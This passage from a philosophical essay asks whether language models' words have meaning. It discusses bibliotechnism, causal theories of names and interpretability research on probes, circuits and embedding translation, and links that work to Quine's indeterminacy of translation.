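Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that even "and" means anything in a chatbot's output. A chatbot could probably pass Quine's test for "and". But an electrical circuit shows the same pattern if its output is on only when both inputs are on, and the circuit doesn't mean "and". They conclude that the pattern shows something about meaning only if the parts being joined are already meaningful sentences.

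Quine's test relies on assent, but, as George objected, Quine never said what makes a sound or gesture count as assent. A chatbot's defenders and critics disagree about whether its "Yes" counts, so no list of its yeses and noes can settle whether it means anything.

### Meaning inherited from human writing

Lederman and Mahowald develop a view they call bibliotechnism, which holds that language models, like libraries and photocopiers, have no beliefs or intentions. On this view, a model's outputs have meaning only because the human writing they derive from does. The paper's example is a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare, which refers to Shakespeare even if the photocopier made it by accident.

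Language models produce sentences nobody has written before, which makes it difficult to explain how those sentences could get their meaning from earlier text. Lederman and Mahowald respond by describing a simple program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". This is false, but it seems meaningful, because "Plato" gets its reference from earlier uses and the rest of the sentence keeps its structure. A program that strung together single words at random might produce the same sentence by luck, but they judge that the sentence would then mean nothing.

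They think language models are more like the program that replaces names. A model trained on intelligible text reliably produces intelligible text, and one trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the model responds only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose writing looks exactly like English but means something very different. A model trained on that writing would end up with the same settings and produce the same outputs as one trained on English.

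This reply seems too strong. A photocopier in that community would also make the same copies as ours, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have the meaning of the original. Their example changes what the writing means without making it unintelligible, so it doesn't show that models are insensitive to whether text is intelligible.

A different defence relies on the history of names. As Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe it, Mandelkern and Linzen use an example much like Kripke's about Gödel, in which someone refers to the mathematician Peano even though her only belief about him is false. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can refer to Peano in the same way, because it acquired the name from people who used it for him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Kripke required each speaker to intend to use a name as earlier speakers did. Someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon"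 because she likes the sound lacks that intention, so she is not talking about the emperor.

### Names that nobody has used before

Lederman and Mahowald found a case that is harder for bibliotechnism to explain. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who they were. It produced the name "Marion Starlight" and described someone who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. If nobody had used the name for him before, its reference could not have come from human writing.

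Human intentions might enter in some other way, but Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each suggestion:

- The people who rated the model's answers during training might have given its words a connection to the world. But models without such training also produce apparently meaningful text.
- The model's makers might have intended its words to refer to things. But another team could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only one of the two produced meaningful text.
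- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the description. But the request could have come from a program that generates text at random.
- The reader's interpretation might give the name its reference. But if a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, a listener could learn about the weather from it, and the noise still wouldn't be an English word.

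If the model has intentions, the example is easy to explain, because the model can introduce a name as a person does. Lederman and Mahowald therefore count the example as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them. Anyone persuaded by Block's look-up machine will want more evidence than behaviour that such attitudes would explain well. Lederman and Mahowald also have some sympathy with a simpler response, that most outputs inherit their meaning but the invented names don't mean anything.

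The example is weaker than it looks, because the description also fits Saint-Just quite well, who too served on the Committee and died with Robespierre. An observer could ask the model where Marion Starlight was born. If it nearly always answered Arras, Robespierre's birthplace, that would be good evidence that the name referred to him. If it sometimes answered Decize, where Saint-Just was born, the name might not yet have referred to anyone in particular. People who invent a name for someone they have in mind rarely face this kind of indeterminacy.

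### Theories of language and theories of mind

Grindrod thinks many philosophers are wrong to start by asking whether models have meaningful mental states. He doubts that training a model to predict text could give it such states, but he argues that its words can still be meaningful, because language users rely on a system that already exists.

Grindrod adapts Gareth Evans's account of names, which distinguishes between producers and consumers. The producers of a name can recognise its bearer and add new information about him. Consumers only pick up information already in circulation, as everyone now does with Aristotle, but they still use the name in the fullest sense. Grindrod regards language models as consumers. Evans thought a speaker also had to intend to take part in a particular practice of naming, partly to deal with names that several people share. Grindrod has to leave out this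 condition, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider essential.

A model that processes images might be more than a consumer of names. If it can recognise a named rabbit in new photographs and report that the rabbit has lost an ear, it does part of what Evans expected of producers.

Grindrod's other source is the American philosopher Ruth Millikan, who explained the meaning of words by their history. People keep repeating a word or a type of sentence because it serves a purpose for both speaker and hearer. Statements, for example, survive because they often give hearers true beliefs. A use of a word belongs to this history if the word's purpose helps to explain why someone or something repeated it. The ant's trail has the shape of a sentence by coincidence, so no such purpose explains it. Grindrod argues that a word's purpose does help to explain a model's output, because the model has picked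 up the factors that led people to use the word. He admits that the explanation works differently for a person, who doesn't choose words by analysing a huge record of how others used them.

Søgaard identifies five views in this debate and adds his own. The table gives his classification.

| View | Do a model's words have inferential meaning? | Do they refer to things? |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
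| Inferential meaning only | Yes | No |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes, because the model organises words much as the world organises things |
| Chains of communication | Yes | Yes, because the words come from people who used them to refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training with human feedback |
| Søgaard's view | Yes | Yes, through matching structure for some words and chains of communication for others |

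He suspects that people who say models have only syntax really mean that the models' words don't refer to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are an exception, since they deny that even "and" has a meaning.

Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer. He imagines a language model that already converses so well that training it as a chatbot changes none of its parameters. The chatbot and the original model are then identical, yet on this view only the chatbot's words refer to anything. People could copy both files until nobody knew which copies were meaningful. He also objects to explaining reference by chains of communication alone, because a model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would have the same causal ties to human writing as a good model.

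### Minds with unfamiliar contents

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it understands a question about the capital of France. They reject the inference from "it predicts text" to "it *just* predicts text", which they compare to saying that a hundred-dollar bill is just dyed linen and cotton. This is a fair complaint about many dismissive remarks, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say what the mechanism lacks.

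Cappelen and Dever also deny that a system's odd mistakes show that it has no mind. Aliens with perfect memories might notice that people can't say what happened 742 days ago and conclude, wrongly, that people have no minds. But Cappelen and Dever allow that an AI system could have a mind with contents quite unlike those of human thought.

That possibility makes it harder to assume that a chatbot means what people mean by the same English words. A system might answer "Paris" because it understands "capital of France" as people do, or because it associates the phrase with some unfamiliar content that leads to the same answer. If the difference appeared in other answers, an observer could look for it there, as she could with the child's "more". If it appeared in no answer the system would give, Quine would deny that the meanings differed.

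### What a model says about itself

These disagreements affect how to read a model's statements about its own states. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a model's outputs are not testimony, because they don't assert anything. If they are right, "I am not sure about this" doesn't report a lack of confidence. Readers could still use the sentence as a sign of error, though not as testimony, if it appeared more often before wrong answers than before right ones.

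Interpretationists can treat the same sentence as an expression of belief if that helps to predict what the model will do, for example that it will change its answer when questioned. But Lederman and Mahowald stress that beliefs in this sense don't require consciousness or feeling, and they doubt that language models have either. On their account, we could correctly say that a model believes it is in pain without any reason to think that it feels pain.

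Bibliotechnism has particular trouble with the word "I". In a photocopied diary, "I was tired" is about the person who wrote the diary. A model's "I" comes from the writing of millions of people, and its sentence is presumably not about any of them. The model's "I" might inherit the general rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking, but bibliotechnists deny that the model is a speaker. Søgaard considers it an open question whether a model can acquire the special role of such words from patterns in text alone.

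## Would a language model's internal states settle what it means?

Demichelis compares Quine's linguist with engineers who try to find out what a machine's words designate. The engineers have an advantage because they can look inside the machine. A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple units connected in layers. Each unit, or neuron, produces a number for every piece of text the model processes. Anyone who has the model's files can record these numbers, change some of them and run the model again. Carnap's investigator used a robot's blueprint to predict its answers, but these records might also show what a model's answers mean.

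### Finding a state and changing it

Researchers often assign content to an internal state by training a classifier, a small program that sorts patterns of activity, and then altering the activity. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes how one team did this in 2023 with a network trained on Othello, a board game whose discs are black on one side and white on the other:

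1. They recorded the network's activity during games in which they knew where every disc was.
2. They trained a classifier to tell from the activity whether there was a black disc on a particular square, such as e4. Its success showed that the activity carried information about that square.
3. They changed the activity from the pattern for a black disc on e4 to the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited a white disc there.

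The last step matters because a classifier can pick up a correlation that the network never uses.

These steps can rule out some interpretations of a state but not others. The table shows when a state should be active under each of three interpretations.

| What the state stands for | Black disc on e4, Black to move | Black disc on e4, White to move |
|---|---|---|
| A black disc on e4 | Active | Active |
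| A disc on e4 that belongs to the player to move | Active | Inactive |
| A disc on e4 with its white side down | Active | Active |

An observer can test the suggestion about the player to move by waiting a turn. But no position separates the other two interpretations, because every black disc has its white side down, just as wherever there is a rabbit there are undetached rabbit parts. Changing the state doesn't separate them either, since the effect on the network's moves is the same under both interpretations.

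### Scar and Simba

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, altered language models directly, without training a classifier. He used questions that take two steps to answer. One leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris, and another leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar.

For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons. He replaced their values with the ones they had when the model answered only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" If the neurons help the model move from one step to the next, the model should stop early and answer "Simba". The table shows how often the model's answer began with the answer to the intermediate step.

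| Model | 12 selected neurons | 12 random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9 of 11 questions | 0 of 11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 of 11 questions | 0 of 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 questions | 0 of 10 |

This result does not show that the 12 neurons stand for Simba. Copying in values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the models' preference for the right answer, typically by about 85% to 92%, though these estimates are very uncertain. Part of the effect therefore came from disrupting the right answer, and Yavuz does not claim that the neurons represent only the intermediate step.

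He found a clearer warning when he gave a smaller model multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right option by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had during questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because their values hardly varied from one question to the next. Neurons can therefore help a model answer a question without representing what the question is about.

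### What would make a state a belief?

Chalmers wants researchers to identify a system's beliefs and goals as well as the concepts it is using. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew the complete statement, they would still need to know the system's attitude towards it. A system that represents a war could believe that one has started, want one to start, or only be supposing that one has.

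Chalmers proposes a program that would keep a "thought log" of these attitudes. While a system played chess, the log might record that the system had the goal of winning and gave a particular move an 80% chance of achieving it. Lewis asked how the physical facts about Karl determine what he believes, desires and means, and Chalmers asks a similar question about a system's computations and, where relevant, its surroundings. Lewis's interpreter was imaginary, but Chalmers points out that researchers can know nearly everything about an AI system's computations.

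To write such a log, the program needs a theory of which computational facts give a state its content. Chalmers calls this psychosemantics, and says that most existing theories rely on one or both of two conditions:

- **Information.** A state represents rabbits if it is reliably active when rabbits are present, under suitable conditions.
- **Use.** A state represents rabbits if it leads to further processing and behaviour directed at rabbits.

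A classifier tests whether a state carries information about something, while changing the state tests how the model uses it. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those ideas but often leaves the content indeterminate. Combining the two conditions would exclude many bad interpretations, but neither separates rabbits from undetached rabbit parts, because rabbits and their parts are always found together.

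Even a successful intervention may not amount to changing a belief. Chalmers discusses a 2022 experiment in which researchers edited a model so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The output then included advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, which suggests that the edit had changed more than one phrase. But when researchers gave the model the opening "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally make both connections.

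Other research has found states that combine somewhat as words do. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who used one classifier for names, one for countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. Together, the classifiers could be used to decode "Greg lives in Italy" from a model's activity. This is good evidence against treating the model as a list of unrelated sentences, like the robot that looks up its replies. It shows that something in the model corresponds to "Greg", but not which person or thing that state is about.

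Chalmers proposes a broader notion of belief and desire that doesn't require a mind, in response to critics who deny that AI systems have one. In this sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal. Researchers could use the notion to predict a model's behaviour without deciding whether it understands anything. But this would leave open whether such states are enough for the model to mean anything in the way people do.

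Anyone who accepts Putnam's argument about Twin Earth will also need facts about a model's surroundings to settle what it means. Chalmers suggests that an interpreter who lacks those facts could attribute a thought about "the clear liquid around here" instead of one about water. That attribution would often be enough to predict what the model will do, but it would leave open which liquid the model's word "water" refers to.

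### How many explanations fit one network?

Researchers have to find out which computation a network performs before asking what that computation is about. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual standards for explaining a network's computation pick out only one explanation. They studied networks trained to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, and output 1 in either case.

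Researchers have two ways to look for the method a network uses. They can find a circuit, a part of the network that still gives the right answers when they remove the rest, and then work out what each neuron in it does. Or they can start with a possible method and look for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps, even when the researchers alter those neurons.

The network that Méloux and colleagues describe in most detail had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could check every circuit. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. These had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. They also tested only two methods of computing "exclusive or" and found that 159 ways of locating them among the neurons passed the test perfectly, including some for each method.

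As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to about 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks.

One circuit can have several interpretations. If a neuron adds its two inputs, for example, an observer has to decide which of its values count as 1.

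| Inputs | Neuron's value | If values above 0.5 count as 1 | If values above 1.5 count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "or" if she draws the line at 0.5, but "and" if she draws it at 1.5. Both descriptions are accurate, and she can know everything about the neuron without having a reason to prefer one. The way later neurons use the value might give her a reason.

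### Are the explanations really rivals?

There may still be a fact about how a network works, despite these results. Often the explanations are incomplete descriptions of the same thing, and a stricter test can eliminate some of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Either neuron alone is enough to produce the right output, so choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B. But if the input is 0 and someone sets B to 1, the whole network outputs 1, while the circuit with only A still outputs 0. Setting A to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only B, so only the circuit with both neurons passes both tests.

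Language models also contain alternative circuits. Yavuz's 12 neurons made a model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, the 12 included two groups with no neuron in common, each enough by itself to produce this preference. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) offers a proof that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour on a task.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that circuits that look different can perform the same computation. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, using groups of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits differed, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

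That is a good reason not to count every difference between circuits as a difference in how a model works, but it may not hold generally. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that the circuits it compares are not functionally interchangeable. Researchers can also find different circuits when they use different examples, and *Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a method that guarantees a degree of stability. A stable circuit would be better evidence about how a model works, though it could still have more than one interpretation.

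Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, raise a more basic difficulty. To say that a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a rule that matches the network's states to the algorithm's steps. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under reasonable assumptions, such a rule exists for any neural network and any algorithm if the rule can be arbitrarily complicated. Similarly, an elaborate enough codebook could turn a shopping list into *Hamlet*. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses older arguments by Putnam and Searle that loose standards make it trivial to say that a physical system performs a computation.

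In practice, most researchers allow only linear rules, which roughly add up neurons' values with fixed weights. This excludes the most contrived matches, but it assumes that models store information linearly. Lewis needed a similar restriction, and his was a preference for natural properties. The restriction on networks has the advantage that researchers can test whether simple rules predict successfully on new inputs, but those predictions are still about what the network does.

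Méloux and colleagues suggest that having several explanations of a network may not matter if the purpose is to predict or control it. It matters more if the purpose is to find out what the network means, and even a single agreed explanation would not settle that. The same wiring that computes "exclusive or" could be used to indicate that two light switches are in different positions or that two voters disagree.

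### Translation without a dictionary

Perhaps the relations among a language's sentences could settle what a model means, even though the wiring alone cannot. Many models turn a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Two unrelated models' embeddings of the same text usually have nothing obvious in common. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a program to translate one model's embeddings into another's without ever showing it both models' embeddings of the same text.

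The program received a million embeddings from each model, with different passages used for each. It learned to produce embeddings that another network could not distinguish from the target model's own. It also had to keep the embeddings of similar texts close together, and to recover nearly the original embedding after translating it into the other model's form and back.

The researchers tested translation between five text models in 20 directions. They compared each translated embedding with 8,192 candidates, and the closest candidate was the right one in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the direction. Random guessing would be right about once in 8,192 attempts.

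The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. For medical records, the success rate fell to 1% between some models. Translation to or from a model trained partly on images succeeded between 0% and 72% of the time. In a separate test with unrelated models, only 3 of 15 training runs succeeded. Jha and colleagues could recognise the failures because they knew the right answers, but a linguist without a bilingual's help would need another way to detect them.

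Even so, this is impressive evidence that texts can be matched using only the relations among them. But the models had all learned from human writing, and the translator was trained on passages from one collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. Two communities with less in common might be harder to match.

Jha and colleagues also used translated embeddings to recover information about emails from the energy company Enron. With some pairs of models, a chatbot rated the recovered text as revealing something about 80% of the emails. They could recover this information because they could give the target model English texts and see which embeddings it produced. If both models had been unknown to them, they could have matched the two collections of numbers without learning that any of the numbers concerned Enron.

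### Sharks, whales and symmetry

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, had asked when translation without parallel texts should be possible, with sperm whales in mind. One of their examples uses three Welsh sentences and four English ones:

- **Welsh:** "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog", "bwytaodd siarc eog"
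- **English:** "sharks eat salmon", "salmon eat herring", "sharks eat sharks", "herring eat mysidacea"

A reader can match the Welsh words to the English ones without seeing a fish. "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". "Siarc" appears twice in one sentence, and "sharks" is the only English word that does, so "siarc" should mean "sharks". "Eog" is the only other word that appears with "siarc", so it should mean "salmon", which leaves "herring" for "bennog".

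Their mathematical model treats a language as a network of things connected by facts of this kind. With at least 99% probability, the share of sentences that the best-scoring translator gets wrong is at most a constant times

(log *n*)/(α²*d*) + (1/α)√((*r* log *n*)/*m*)

English describes *n* things, each with *d* connections on average, and the other language describes *r* of them. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how far the two bodies of knowledge agree, and *m* is the number of foreign sentences available. Collecting more sentences reduces only the part of the formula that contains *m*. If α halves, *d* must quadruple to keep the other part the same. Translation should therefore be easier when the languages are rich and their speakers know much the same things.

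The remaining errors can come from symmetries. Suppose an unknown language has three sentences, which mean "mok beats tiv", "tiv beats sul" and "sul beats mok". An English speaker recognises the game of rock, paper, scissors, but three translations fit equally well.

| "Mok" | "Tiv" | "Sul" |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | Scissors | Paper |
| Scissors | Paper | Rock |
| Paper | Rock | Scissors |

More sentences about what beats what can't help, because each word has the same place in the pattern. If the translator could also reinterpret "beats" as "loses to", all six ways of pairing the words would work. Another kind of sentence, such as one meaning "people write on sul", could break the symmetry. A large language has so many connections between its words that few such symmetries are likely to survive.

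Goldwasser and colleagues also explain how someone translating whale communication could use general knowledge to detect bad translations. If she always translated the whales' term for "reef" as "ocean basin", she would eventually report many sea turtles in a deep basin, where they don't live. She could change her translation of "turtle" as well, but that would make other translations implausible. Rejecting translations on these grounds is a form of charity, since it assumes that the whales mostly say plausible things.

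But even if only one match is possible, it pairs words only with other words. A family tree and a map of a river with its tributaries could have exactly the same shape, with only one way to match them point by point, and that match would not make the map about a family. This is a difficulty for Søgaard's suggestion that some of a model's words refer to things because the model's structure matches the world's. Something besides shape has to make the map about the river rather than the family, and a causal theorist would look for it in how people made and use the map. Proxy functions raise the same difficulty for a whole language, because they replace the objects its words refer to and keep the structure.

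Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that a correct translator exists. They imagine a mermaid who is fluent in both English and the whales' language, and define a mistake as a departure from what she would say. They also mention two beings who talk through an erroneous translator and both find the conversation natural. If the translator swapped "rock" and "paper", the two would discover the mistake when they played rock-paper-scissors. Quine would deny that there was a mistake if no conversation or shared activity could ever reveal it.
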